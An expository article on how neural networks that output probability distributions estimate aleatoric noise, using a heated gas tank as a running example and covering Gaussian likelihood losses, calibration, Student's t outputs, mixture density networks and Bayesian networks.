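# How neural networks that predict distributions separate noise from signal

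## Signal, noise and networks that predict distributions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure runs the function on many examples, each an input with a known target, and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the targets. Predicting a quantity, such as a price or a pressure, is called regression, and the usual regression network returns one number per input. Some networks instead return a probability distribution, which describes the values the target might take and how likely each one is. This is useful because in real data the same input often comes with different targets on different occasions, and a single number doesn't show how far apart those targets might be.

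Consider a sealed tank of gas with a thermometer on its wall and a pressure sensor inside. The network receives the temperature, x, and has to predict the sensor's reading, y. Gas in a closed container presses harder as it warms, so if the readings average 100 kilopascals at 20°C, they average about 134 at 120°C. Individual readings scatter around those averages, and the scatter grows with the heat. Say the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average, is 1 kilopascal at 20°C and 5 at 120°C. In symbols,

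y = f(x) + e(x).

Here f(x) is the signal, the part of the target that the input determines. For the tank, it is the average reading at temperature x. The remainder, e(x), is the noise, which averages zero. For a given input, its spread would remain even if someone knew the true distribution of readings exactly. Researchers call this spread aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, and usually measure it by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The tank's noise variance is 1 when cool and 25 when hot.

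Noise is constant, or homoscedastic, when its variance is the same for every input. The tank has input-dependent, or heteroscedastic, noise, as do many real instruments. For example, LiDAR measures distance with laser light, and its error is usually proportional to the distance (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

The signal here is the average reading, which may differ from the true pressure. A sensor that always reads 3 kilopascals too high shifts f(x) but adds no scatter, so a network can learn its readings perfectly and still be wrong about the pressure in the tank. Physicists classify such errors as systematic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), this uncertainty persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the underlying assumptions.

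### What training on squared error leaves out

The standard training loss for regression is the squared error, the difference between output and target multiplied by itself. Suppose the network outputs some number a at temperature x. The average squared error over all the readings that could occur at that temperature is

(f(x) − a)² + σ²(x),

where σ²(x) is the noise variance. Only the first term depends on a, and it vanishes when a equals f(x). Minimising squared error therefore drives the output towards the average target. The second term is a floor under the loss, and nothing in the output records how high the floor is. A network that has learned the tank perfectly returns 134 at 120°C, and it would return the same 134 if the sensor were five times steadier.

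Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, worked out exactly which losses lead a model to predict the average. In their example, 100 patients share a symptom. The 90 who have a disease are recorded as 1 and the other 10 as 0. A sufficiently flexible model trained on squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for class labels, outputs the average, 0.9. Training on the fourth power of the difference between output and label would instead give about 0.68.

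For a yes-or-no target, such as whether a patient has a disease, the average determines the whole distribution. A network that predicts the pressure in a tank must also express the spread. A mean-variance network outputs a mean and a variance for each input, and at 120°C it should return a mean of 134 and a variance of 25. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) defines a stochastic neural network as one with randomness in its weights or in the values passed between its layers. Repeated runs on one input therefore produce samples that represent the distribution. A classifier returns a probability for each possible class.

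The mean-variance design goes back to Nix and Weigend (1994), who added an output unit to an ordinary regression network so that it predicted the target's variance as well as its mean. They trained both outputs together with a likelihood loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the targets that occurred, and tested the method on a synthetic problem with a known noise level.

### Four sources of scatter

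*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which concerns optical pulse sensors, describes good metrology practice as identifying and quantifying every source of uncertainty in a prediction. For the tank, there are four such sources.

The most obvious source of noise is the measuring instrument, since a sensor's electronics jitter, especially when hot. Valdenegro-Toro compares this error to measuring a table with a ruler, where each attempt gives a slightly different length and repeating the measurement does not make the next one more precise. Averaging may bring the estimate closer to the true length, but only under assumptions about how the errors behave. People who label data add the same kind of noise when they disagree about a label. A better instrument or a more careful labeller reduces measurement noise from either source.

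Hot gas also churns, so the pressure at the sensor really does fluctuate, and even a perfect instrument would record those fluctuations. An engineer worried about the tank bursting cares about them but not about the sensor's jitter. Both appear as scatter in y. A network given only temperatures and readings can't separate the two, however well it estimates the total scatter. Separating them requires outside knowledge, such as the sensor's test results.

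Inputs that nobody recorded can also make data look random. The thermometer sits on the wall of the tank, and the temperature of the gas inside lags behind the wall's while the tank heats up or cools down. Two pressure readings at a wall temperature of 120°C can differ by several kilopascals because the tank was warming during one and cooling during the other. Near room temperature, where the tank mostly sits idle, the lag hardly matters. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the everyday example of cars that cover different distances on a highway in the same time. The differences look random to a model that isn't given the cars' speeds.

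The fourth source is the model's lack of data. If operators rarely run the tank above 100°C, the training data contain only a few readings from that range. The network's curve there is partly guesswork, and its predictions will miss by more than the noise alone would explain. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find both answers equally likely, as with the coin, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

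They also give an example of how a predicted distribution by itself can hide the difference. One coin is known to be fair, and another has a completely unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins, but it reflects noise for the first and ignorance of the bias for the second.

More data reduces ignorance only if the data come from the right place. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and every training example has input 0. The labels at input 0 are fair coin flips, while the label at input 1 is fixed by a hidden bit that has no effect at input 0. No number of examples at input 0 can reduce a model's uncertainty about the label at input 1, but a single example at input 1 removes it. The tank is a less extreme case,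 because pressure follows a smooth curve and cool readings give some information about warm ones. They give much less information about how widely the readings scatter at 120°C.

### Why "irreducible" depends on the inputs

Textbooks often define noise as the irreducible part of uncertainty and lack of data as the reducible part, which works only while the list of inputs stays fixed. Suppose the lag between wall and gas accounts for 16 of the tank's noise variance of 25 at 120°C. If an engineer adds the rate of heating as a second input, the network can predict the lag. Those 16 units then move from e(x) into f(x), and the noise variance drops to 9, a standard deviation of 3 kilopascals instead of 5, even though the tank and the sensor have not changed.

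Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about classes. Two classes that can't be told apart where they overlap along one feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available. They add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more examples, so the uncertainty from noise falls while the uncertainty from lack of data rises.

House prices show both effects. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, predicted sale prices in the Ames Housing dataset with intervals meant to contain 90% of the outcomes. The intervals averaged about $95,000 wide with two inputs and about $56,000 with all 80, yet contained nearly the same share of the outcomes, 89% and 88%. By the method's own estimate, the uncertainty from lack of data was 0.03 times the size of the noise with two inputs and nearly eight times its size with all 80. With all the inputs but only a fifth of the training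 examples, the ratio rose to about 250. These ratios depend heavily on how the method scales its two components, so the direction in which they change is more trustworthy than their size.

An extra input can never raise the noise on average, though it can in a particular case. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, imagine a flat of 1,000 square feet on sale for $10 million. Judged on size and price alone, it will almost certainly not sell, so the outcome has little noise. Add the fact that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, and the chance of a sale may move towards one half, where a yes-or-no outcome is noisiest. They avoid calling noise "irreducible", since in practice people can measure more inputs or improve the labels. They are also wary of the phrase "more data", because more examples and more inputs have opposite effects.

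Enough measurements might remove noise entirely. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that the roll of a die, the standard example of pure chance, is a physical process, and that someone who measured its starting position and every rotation could predict the number. They define noise as the variance of the target given the inputs actually in use, and count all other uncertainty as lack of knowledge. By that definition, a gambler who calls the roll pure noise and an ideal physicist who calls it noise-free are both right, because they have different inputs. Engineers had reached a similar position earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify uncertainty as noise or lack of knowledge according to whether the modeller sees a way to reduce it.

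The tank's noise variance is defined only once we specify which inputs the network receives. After that, a network's estimate of it can be right or wrong.

### Held-out data and calibration

The natural way to check a noise estimate is against the residuals, the observed targets minus the predicted means, but training shrinks residuals. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they are flexible enough to fit every training target exactly, noise included. If one hot reading in the training data happened to be 139, such a network can bend its curve to pass through 139 instead of 134. The residual is then zero, and so is any noise estimate that relies on it. Held-out data avoids this problem because it plays no part in fitting the mean. For this reason, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend fitted the first version of the mean on one half of their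 data and the first version of the variance on the other half.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that deep networks are so flexible that one can safely assume some setting of the weights comes close to the best possible predictor, so the remaining difficulty is finding it with limited data. Gruber and colleagues reject this for much real work, because it assumes that all the relevant inputs are present and free of measurement error.

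The most common test of a predicted distribution is calibration, which checks whether 90% of outcomes fall inside the network's 90% intervals, and likewise for other percentages. Nix and Weigend ran an early version of this test. On their synthetic problem, 67.0% of 100,000 new outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact bell curve. On recordings of a laser's intensity, two predicted standard deviations covered 94.9% of the training targets but only 88.0% of the later ones.

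Calibration on average is a weak guarantee. Suppose half the readings from the tank are taken at 20°C and half at 120°C, with bell-shaped scatter, and a network gives every prediction the same 90% interval of plus or minus 6.4 kilopascals. The interval contains practically all of the cool readings and 80% of the hot ones, or 90% overall. The network is therefore calibrated on average, although its interval is about four times too wide at 20°C and too narrow at 120°C. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish coverage averaged over all inputs from coverage at each input, and note that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case. Coverage at each input is much harder to check, since there may be only one reading at any exact temperature.

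In simulations with constant noise, Azizi and colleagues found that intervals from a noise estimate alone covered about the right share of outcomes where training examples were plentiful, but too few where examples were sparse. A tank that seldom runs hot has the worst form of this problem, with the fewest readings at the temperatures where each reading is least reliable. This raises the questions of whether a network that predicts distributions estimates the noise correctly when the true noise is known, and whether its estimate remains accurate where the training data are both noisy and sparse.

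## Learning a mean and a variance from noisy targets

The training data for the tank are pairs of a temperature and a reading, with no labels for how much of each reading is noise. A mean-variance network can still learn the noise level, because its loss depends on the whole predicted distribution and is lowest when the predicted spread matches the spread of the targets.

### The loss and its gradients

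Most mean-variance networks describe the target with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. If the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², the probability density of a target y is

p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²).

A good prediction gives a high density to the target that occurred. Taking the natural logarithm and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise, the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

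L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

plus a constant that has no effect on training. The second term is the squared error divided by the variance, so a large residual costs little if the predicted variance is also large. That term alone would favour an endlessly growing variance, which the logarithm makes expensive. With a fixed variance, only the squared error is left to minimise. Astronomers still train on this loss: *A value-added catalogue of neural network-based europium abundances for GALAH DR4* (2025) uses it, multiplied by two, to estimate how much europium stars contain.

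For a residual of 2, the two terms are 0 and 2.00 at σ² = 1, for a total loss of 2.00. At σ² = 4 they are 0.69 and 0.50, for a total of 1.19. At σ² = 16 the second term is close to zero, but the logarithmic term has grown to 1.39 and the loss is 1.51. Of the three variances, 4 gives the lowest loss, and it is the square of the residual.

The gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each output, show why:

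∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴)

Gradient descent moves the mean μ towards the target, in smaller steps where the predicted variance σ² is large. The gradient in σ² is zero when the variance equals the squared residual. For a squared residual of 4, it is −1.5 at σ² = 1 and only +0.02 at σ² = 16, so training corrects a variance that is too small much faster than one that is too large.

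### From single residuals to a variance

One squared residual is a poor estimate of the noise. Suppose the tank's records contain four readings at 120°C: 127, 133, 135 and 141. Their average is 134, so the residuals are −7, −1, 1 and 7, and the best variances for the four readings taken singly would be 49, 1, 1 and 49. A network that receives the same temperature four times can output only one variance. The average loss over the four readings is

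½ log σ² + 25/(2σ²),

which is lowest at σ² = 25, the average of the squared residuals. Four readings would rarely land so exactly on the true value, but the principle holds for any number.

Real temperatures seldom repeat exactly. The four readings might come from 119.6, 119.9, 120.2 and 120.5°C, and the network could in principle output a different variance for each. But the same weights produce all the outputs, so a change that raises the variance at 119.6°C usually raises it at 119.9°C too. The predicted variance therefore settles near the average squared residual of nearby readings.

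With unlimited data, the same argument gives the exact optimum. Write v(x) for the true noise variance, to keep it apart from the predicted σ². As in squared-error training, the average squared residual at input x is v(x) + (f(x) − μ)², so the average loss is

½ log σ² + [v(x) + (f(x) − μ)²]/(2σ²).

The best μ is f(x), whatever the variance. Setting μ to f(x) leaves v(x) in the brackets, so the best σ² is v(x). This derivation doesn't assume that the noise is Gaussian. Even if the noise is lopsided, a sufficiently flexible network minimizes the Gaussian loss by predicting the correct mean and variance, though intervals calculated from a Gaussian would then be wrong.

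Training may not reach the optimum. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine wave with very little noise. The fit was still poor after ten million updates, because dividing by σ² weakens learning wherever the predicted variance is large. If the mean is stuck at 131 instead of 134, the formula gives a best variance of 25 + 9 = 34, where 9 is the squared error in the mean, so the network counts part of the signal as noise.

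If the noise is constant, a simpler method is to fit the mean by squared error and then set the variance to the average squared residual, as *Variational Variance* (Stirn and Knowles, 2021) describes. When the noise varies, this method still gives a single variance. For a tank with half its readings at 20°C, where the true variance is 1, and half at 120°C, where it is 25, the method gives 13 at both temperatures.

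### The assumption that separates signal from noise

A single reading of 139 could be a signal of 134 plus noise of 5, or a signal of 139 with no noise, and one reading isn't enough to tell which. Mean-variance networks assume that the signal and the noise variance change smoothly with the input, while the noise is independent from one example to the next. Neighbouring examples then have nearly the same signal but different noise, so averaging over them gives an estimate of the signal because the noise tends to cancel.

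Estimating a variance depends more on nearby examples than estimating a mean does. Stirn and Knowles report an argument by Detlefsen and colleagues that a single example with no others nearby is enough to update the mean, but not enough to update the variance unless the mean is already known. Detlefsen and colleagues therefore built training batches that grouped each example with its nearest neighbours.

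Errors are not independent if the tank's sensor drifts so that all readings on one day share an offset. Suppose the noise variance of 25 at 120°C consists of 16 from these daily offsets and 9 from scatter within a day. If the hot readings come from many days, the network can recover the full 25. If an operator took them all on one afternoon when the sensor read 4 kilopascals too high, the network learns a mean of 138 and a variance of 9. Held-out data from the same afternoon would match these predictions, so only readings from another day would reveal the error.

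In the extreme case, a biased instrument gives every example the same error. Leung and Bovy (2018), in *Deep learning of multi-element abundances from high-resolution spectroscopic data*, trained a network to estimate the temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition of stars from their spectra, the light of each star split by wavelength. The labels came from the automatic pipeline of APOGEE, a large survey of stars. Leung and Bovy warn that the network will learn any systematic bias in the pipeline. Adjusting the loss cannot remove such a bias. They instead removed stars cooler than 4,000 kelvin or hotter than 5,500 from the training data, because the pipeline may be inaccurate at those temperatures.

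The assumption is also fragile when each input has only one target, as in most regression data. With one input variable, such as temperature, examples usually have close neighbours. With hundreds of variables, most examples are far from all the others, and Stirn and Knowles note that distances between nearest neighbours can be meaningless for data such as photographs. A very flexible network can then fit each target exactly and shrink the variance towards zero. Conversely, if the pressure rippled with every tenth of a degree and the readings were a degree apart, the network would count the ripple as noise.

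### Surrogates for scientific simulations

Repeated targets are scarce, but a scientist can get them from a simulation by running it again at exactly the same input. A surrogate model is a fast approximation trained on the results of a slow simulation. Some simulations use random numbers, so their surrogates need to predict a spread.

Pourkamali-Anaraki, Husseini and Stapleton (2024), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) for Modeling Aleatoric Uncertainty in Scientific Machine Learning*, tested mean-variance networks on such problems. They began with a curve with known noise, y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1(2 + x), for x between −1 and 1. The noise is three times as large at x = 1 as at x = −1. They drew ten outputs at each of 100 training inputs and 50 test inputs, to compare the network's predictions with the average and range of the ten outputs.

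The best network predicted the averages well, with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method for surrogates, did equally well on the averages, at 0.976. But the version tested assumes constant noise, and the widths of its intervals had a slightly negative correlation with the observed ranges. Another network, with three layers of two units, followed the curve but gave intervals that were much too wide where x was small.

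They then used the Ishigami function, a wavy test function of three inputs, and a program that generates the microstructure of fibre-reinforced composites. The program places fibres at random and then simulates how they move, so identical settings give different microstructures. The correlation between predicted and observed intervals was 0.83 for the Ishigami function and nearly 0.80 for the composites.

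These correlations understate how well the networks did, because the range of ten outputs is only a rough measure of spread. On the cubic curve, even a network that output the exact noise level everywhere would reach a correlation of only about 0.73. Its 90% intervals would also be about 7% wider than the average range of ten draws, which may explain some of the slight excess width the study found.

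Other simulations have almost no noise. Particle physicists calculate amplitudes, which determine how likely a collision is to produce a given outcome, and the calculation gives the same answer each time. A mean-variance network trained on amplitudes still predicts a variance above zero, because it never fits them perfectly. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (Bahl, Braun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the learned σ to noise in the data and the limited flexibility of the network. In the formula for the average loss, the noise variance v(x) is zero, so only the squared error of the mean remains. *Amplitude Surrogates for Multi-Jet Processes* (2025) therefore does not treat σ as data noise. The predicted variance is still useful because it reduces the weight of difficult regions during training and flags predictions that are likely to be poor.

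Physicists can also test a network by adding a known amount of noise to its training data. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) added Gaussian noise of 2% or 5% to the training amplitudes, and the learned uncertainty reproduced the added level. When the added noise is much larger than the network's own error, the predicted variance is a good estimate of the noise.

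### Instrument noise and real randomness

Even a perfect estimate of the noise variance gives only the total, not each source's share. Once the engineer has added the rate of heating as an input, the tank's noise variance at 120°C is 9. Suppose 4 comes from the sensor's jitter and 5 from the churning of the gas. Because the variances of independent errors add, the total would be the same if all 9 came from the sensor.

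If the manufacturer's tests show that the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2, the engineer can subtract its variance to get 9 − 4 = 5. The gas pressure therefore fluctuates with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 kilopascals. Subtracting the standard deviations instead would give 3 − 2 = 1, less than half the correct value.

If she has no test certificate, she can mount an identical sensor beside the first and read both at the same moment. The true pressure is the same for both, so it cancels when she subtracts one reading from the other. The difference has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and half of that is the variance of one sensor's jitter. This works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Cooling the tank and heating it to 120°C again would not help, because the gas churns differently each time and the repeated readings have the full variance of 9.

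Mistaking measurement error for real variation can distort a scientific result. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) simulates the velocities of 1,000 stars in a cluster. The true velocities have a standard deviation of 1.02 kilometres per second, but the measured velocities, with errors ranging from 0.1 to 1.5, have a standard deviation of 1.36. Astronomers use the spread of velocities to work out a cluster's mass, which grows with the square of the spread. Using 1.36 instead of 1.02 would overestimate the mass by nearly 80%.

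A known measurement error can go directly into the loss. If k is the known error variance of a target, the network trains on

½ log(k + σ²) + (y − μ)²/(2(k + σ²)),

and σ² now has to explain only the remainder. For the tank, k is 4, the best total is 9 and the network learns σ² = 5.

Leung and Bovy used this loss for their stars. The APOGEE pipeline estimates an error for each label, so k differs from star to star and from one chemical element to another. Labels with large known errors have little influence on the mean, so they could train on 33,407 spectra of uneven quality. About 4.6% of the labels were missing or too uncertain to use, and these were left out of the loss. The learned σ² is the scatter that the stated errors don't account for. If the pipeline underestimates its errors, the difference ends up in σ² and looks like a property of the stars.

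Inputs have errors too. Fallows and Sanders (2024), in *Stellar Atmospheric Parameters From Gaia BP/RP Spectra using Uncertain Neural Networks*, multiplied the errors in their spectra by the slope of the network's output to get the resulting errors in the prediction. In the tank example, the average pressure rises by about 0.34 kilopascals per degree, so a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2°C adds 0.68 kilopascals of scatter, a variance of about 0.46. The loss in Fallows and Sanders adds four variances: the label error, the converted input error, the uncertainty of the network itself, and a learned "excess" for variables that no catalogue records.

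When Fallows and Sanders predict a new star's properties, they leave the label error out of the total uncertainty because it comes from the old catalogue. On stars kept out of training, the typical error in iron content was 0.064 on astronomers' logarithmic scale, close to the reported uncertainty of 0.068. Temperature errors were smaller than the reported uncertainty (52 kelvin against 69), and nitrogen errors were larger (0.052 against 0.040), although some excess is expected when the comparison labels contain errors too.

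*TwinSpecNet* (2026) also learns from APOGEE labels, but with a Gaussian NLL that leaves out the catalogue's stated errors. Its predicted variances therefore include the catalogue's errors as well as any real scatter among similar stars, so they do not measure the same thing as Leung and Bovy's.

### Outliers and Student's t outputs

Real targets often do not follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression*, Ng, Gabriel and colleagues (2017) used 86,796 hospital records to predict how long operations would take. Letting a Gaussian network's variance depend on the input lowered the NLL on test data from 1.11 to 0.73, so the density it gave to the actual durations was typically about 46% higher. The error of the predicted mean hardly changed, at about 44 minutes. A gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long right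 tail, lowered the NLL further to 0.47.

Ng and colleagues had first removed operations recorded as shorter than five minutes or longer than a day, many of which were probably clerical errors. Outliers like these can badly distort a Gaussian fit. Suppose 100 hot readings from the tank have a variance of 25, and an electrical fault pushes one of them 60 kilopascals too high. Its squared residual of 3,600 adds 36 to the average squared residual, which raises the best variance from 25 to about 60. The intervals for all predictions near 120°C are then more than 50% too wide.

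Student's t-distribution looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, so it treats extreme values as less surprising. It has a centre μ, a scale τ and a number ν, called the degrees of freedom, that sets the weight of the tails. A small ν gives heavy tails, and as ν grows the distribution approaches the Gaussian. Its NLL is

L = log τ + ((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + (y − μ)²/(ντ²)) + terms in ν alone.

The squared residual is now inside a logarithm, which limits its effect. For a residual r, the gradient with respect to μ has size (ν + 1)r/(ντ² + r²). With τ = 5 and ν = 5, a residual of 5 gives a gradient of 0.20, the same as under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The faulty reading's residual of 60 gives 0.10, compared with 2.40 under that Gaussian. However extreme the reading is, its effect on the scale is no more than that of a squared residual of 150.

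In *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) trained networks to output all three parameters of a t-distribution for each input and compared their 90% intervals with those of Gaussian networks. The synthetic data followed a straight line with noise that grew with x, and 10% of the examples had additional noise.

| Data | Range of targets | Network | Width, Gaussian | Width, Student's t |
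|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic line with outliers | about 15 before noise | 1 layer of 16 units | 6.36 | 5.20 |
| Strength of concrete | 80 | 1 layer of 32 units | 130.43 | 18.86 |
| Energy use of buildings | 37 | 1 layer of 32 units | 15.57 | 5.90 |
| Student performance | 90 | 1 layer of 32 units | 185.29 | 6.72 |
| Student performance | 90 | 3 layers of 32 units | 8.98 | 7.02 |

On the synthetic data, both kinds of interval contained 95% of the test targets, so the t network's narrower intervals did not reduce coverage. On the energy data, the t network's intervals contained slightly too few targets, a median of 88%. On the concrete data, neither network's intervals consistently contained 90%.

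The largest gaps in the table probably have little to do with outliers. An interval 90 points wide could contain every student's score, so an average width of 185 means the Gaussian network had trained badly. All the networks ran with nearly the same settings and little tuning. With three layers, the Gaussian network's intervals shrank to 8.98, and the t network's advantage fell to about a fifth, much the same as on the synthetic data. The t loss seems to be more tolerant of outliers and easier to train, and the easier training may matter more on ordinary data.

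In *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) tested Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random draws, on known functions with added noise of known shape. They took the width of the predicted distribution from the spread of repeated runs. With thousands of examples, a t-distribution with ν fixed at 5 usually gave the best predictions, even when the noise was Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution did at least as well when the noise was Gaussian and the data had only 300 examples, and it often did better when Gaussian noise was very strong. Matching the distribution to the noise therefore mattered less than they had expected.

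When the noise was strongly lopsided, the t networks often had larger squared error in their point predictions than the Gaussian networks, though their distributions as a whole scored better. Their squared error was larger because the centre of a fitted t-distribution matches the average target only if the noise is symmetric, whereas predicting the average minimises the Gaussian loss whatever the shape of the noise.

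Bahl and colleagues found that t outputs improved the calibration of networks with only a few inputs but did not help in predicting amplitudes for collisions that produce a Z boson and gluons. They explain this by the central limit theorem. When a problem has many inputs, a network's error is often the sum of many small, roughly independent errors, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

The t-distribution also makes the noise level harder to state. Bahl and colleagues note that its variance is τ²ν/(ν − 2) for ν above 2, so τ² alone understates it. With τ = 5 and ν = 5, the variance is about 42, not 25. For ν between 1 and 2, a range that Pourkamali-Anaraki's networks can output, the variance is infinite. Stirn and Knowles found that the undefined or enormous variances of t networks made them poor at generating realistic data. When ν is 2 or less, a network may still give the engineer a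 sensible 90% interval for the tank, but it gives her no finite variance from which to subtract the sensor's variance of 4.

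## Networks that represent noise by drawing random samples

Gaussian and Student's t-distributions have a single peak, but real noise can have several. Suppose a second tank has a valve that is open during half of the hot readings, but nobody records which half. At 120°C the readings average 129.2 kilopascals with the valve open and 138.8 with it closed, with a standard deviation of 1.4 around each average. Together, these readings have a mean of 134 and a variance of 4.8² + 1.4² = 25, the same as the first tank's readings.

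A perfectly trained mean-variance network therefore gives the same output for both tanks. Its Gaussian predicts that 31% of readings fall within 2 kilopascals of 134, but only about 2% do in the second tank. A network that draws random samples does not have this limitation. If a good one is run 1,000 times for the second tank at 120°C, it returns about 500 values near 129 and 500 near 139, and a histogram shows the gap between them.

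Such a network needs the right loss. If training scores each run separately by squared error, the average loss at input x is

v(x) + (f(x) − m)² + s²,

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the network's own outputs. The best s² is zero. For either tank, a network that reproduced the noise faithfully would have a loss of 50, and one that always returned 134 would have a loss of 25. The loss must instead use the probability that the network as a whole gives to the target, averaging over the random draws before taking the logarithm. Some draws can then account for the readings near 129 and others for those near 139.

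### Mixture density networks

That average is easiest to calculate when there are only a few possible draws. A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994, outputs K Gaussians for each input. Each has a mean μₖ, a variance σₖ² and a weight πₖ, and the weights add up to 1. To draw a sample, a program picks one Gaussian with probability πₖ and then draws a value from it. For the second tank at 120°C, two Gaussians with weights of one half, means of 129.2 and 138.8 and standard deviations of 1.4 are exactly right. The loss is

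L = −log Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²),

where N is the Gaussian density. On the second tank it can fall 0.58 below the best loss that a single Gaussian can reach, so the density at the actual readings is typically about 78% higher.

Reaching that optimum is difficult. The gradient for the mean of Gaussian k is ρₖ(μₖ − y)/σₖ², where ρₖ, the responsibility, is that Gaussian's share of the total density at the observed target. If both Gaussians start at 134 with equal variances and weights, they have equal responsibility for every reading, so they receive identical gradients and never separate. If their starting points differ slightly, one Gaussian often spreads over both peaks while the other's weight fades towards zero. This is called mode collapse, and it gives the engineer a mean of 134 and a variance of 25 again. The network can also overfit, because a Gaussian that shrinks onto a single training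 reading lowers the loss without limit. According to *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019), the regularisation used to prevent overfitting leads to mode collapse.

Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, changed the size of the training steps. A natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the predicted distribution. Moving the mean by 1 hardly alters a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 but completely changes one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The exact calculation is intractable for a mixture, so they treat the responsibilities as fixed during each step, which splits the problem into one simple calculation per Gaussian. The gradient for each mean is then multiplied by σₖ²/πₖ and becomes

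(ρₖ/πₖ)(μₖ − y).

The variance cancels, so a broad Gaussian no longer trains slowly. Dividing by πₖ also keeps a Gaussian with a small weight training.

On two well-separated Gaussians, the new method converged in about 500 steps, while the ordinary loss needed more than 5,000. At a learning rate ten times higher, the mixture trained with the ordinary loss collapsed almost entirely onto one component. The entropy of the mixture weights is 0.693 when two components have equal weight and zero when one has all of it. It was 0.010 for the ordinary loss and 0.660 for the new method. On a pair of mirrored sine waves, the new method reached an entropy of 0.693 at all three learning rates, while the ordinary loss averaged between 0.41 and 0.56 and varied widely between runs. The new method added negligible running time.

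The results were less uniform on three standard regression datasets. With the Adam optimiser, the new method had a better test NLL on robot-arm and building-energy data but a worse one on house prices, where it overfitted. With another optimiser, KFAC, the ordinary loss did better on two of the three. Chen and colleagues also report large gains in prediction error, but they measure the error from whichever Gaussian's mean is closest to the target, which can't be identified without knowing the target. Rescaling also can't move a network off an exact local minimum, where the average gradient is zero, so the benefit presumably comes from larger steps before training settles.

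### Random inputs and random weights

A network can also take a random number z as an extra input, drawn from a standard Gaussian for each run. Its output is f(x, z) plus a little simple noise, ε. To imitate the first tank, the network can learn f(x, z) = f(x) + s(x)z, with s equal to 1 at 20°C and 5 at 120°C. For the second tank, it can learn a steep step that gives 129.2 when z is below zero and 138.8 when z is above, with ε adding the scatter of 1.4. Here z represents the position of the valve. The distribution of z never changes, but the network can transform it to match the noise in the data at each temperature.

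Random weights usually represent uncertainty from a lack of data, not noise. Training a Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data. Each draw from the resulting distribution gives a complete network, and Jospin and colleagues treat agreement between draws as low uncertainty and disagreement as high. With few readings near 120°C, many curves fit, so the draws disagree there. More readings at that temperature would bring the draws together, however noisy the readings are. A standard Bayesian neural network adds the noise separately at the output, usually with a constant variance.

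Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, combined random weights, which represent uncertainty from lack of data, with a random input z, which represents noise. Training has to infer both the weights and the value of z behind each example, and exact inference is impractical. A common substitute, variational inference, fits a separate Gaussian to every weight and every z. Its objective rewards a close fit to the targets and penalises Gaussians that stray from the priors. For the example with a reading of 139, the inferred z is positive. That value gives no information about the valve next week, so the network draws z from the prior again for a new prediction.

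To estimate the noise at 120°C, one draws a single set of weights, runs the network many times with those weights and a new z and ε on each run, and measures the spread of the outputs. Repeating this for other sets of weights and averaging the spreads gives the noise estimate. If the weights were also redrawn on every run, the spread would include uncertainty caused by the lack of data as well as noise. A later section explains how to separate the two.

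Depeweg and colleagues measure the spread by entropy, the lowest average NLL that any prediction could achieve. If the first tank's readings follow a bell curve, their entropy at 120°C is 3.03, while the second tank's is 2.45. The second tank is therefore easier to predict, although both variances are 25. Depeweg and colleagues used the noise estimate to choose which examples to label next when the noise was two-peaked or varied with the input, because labelling more examples helps little where the uncertainty is all noise.

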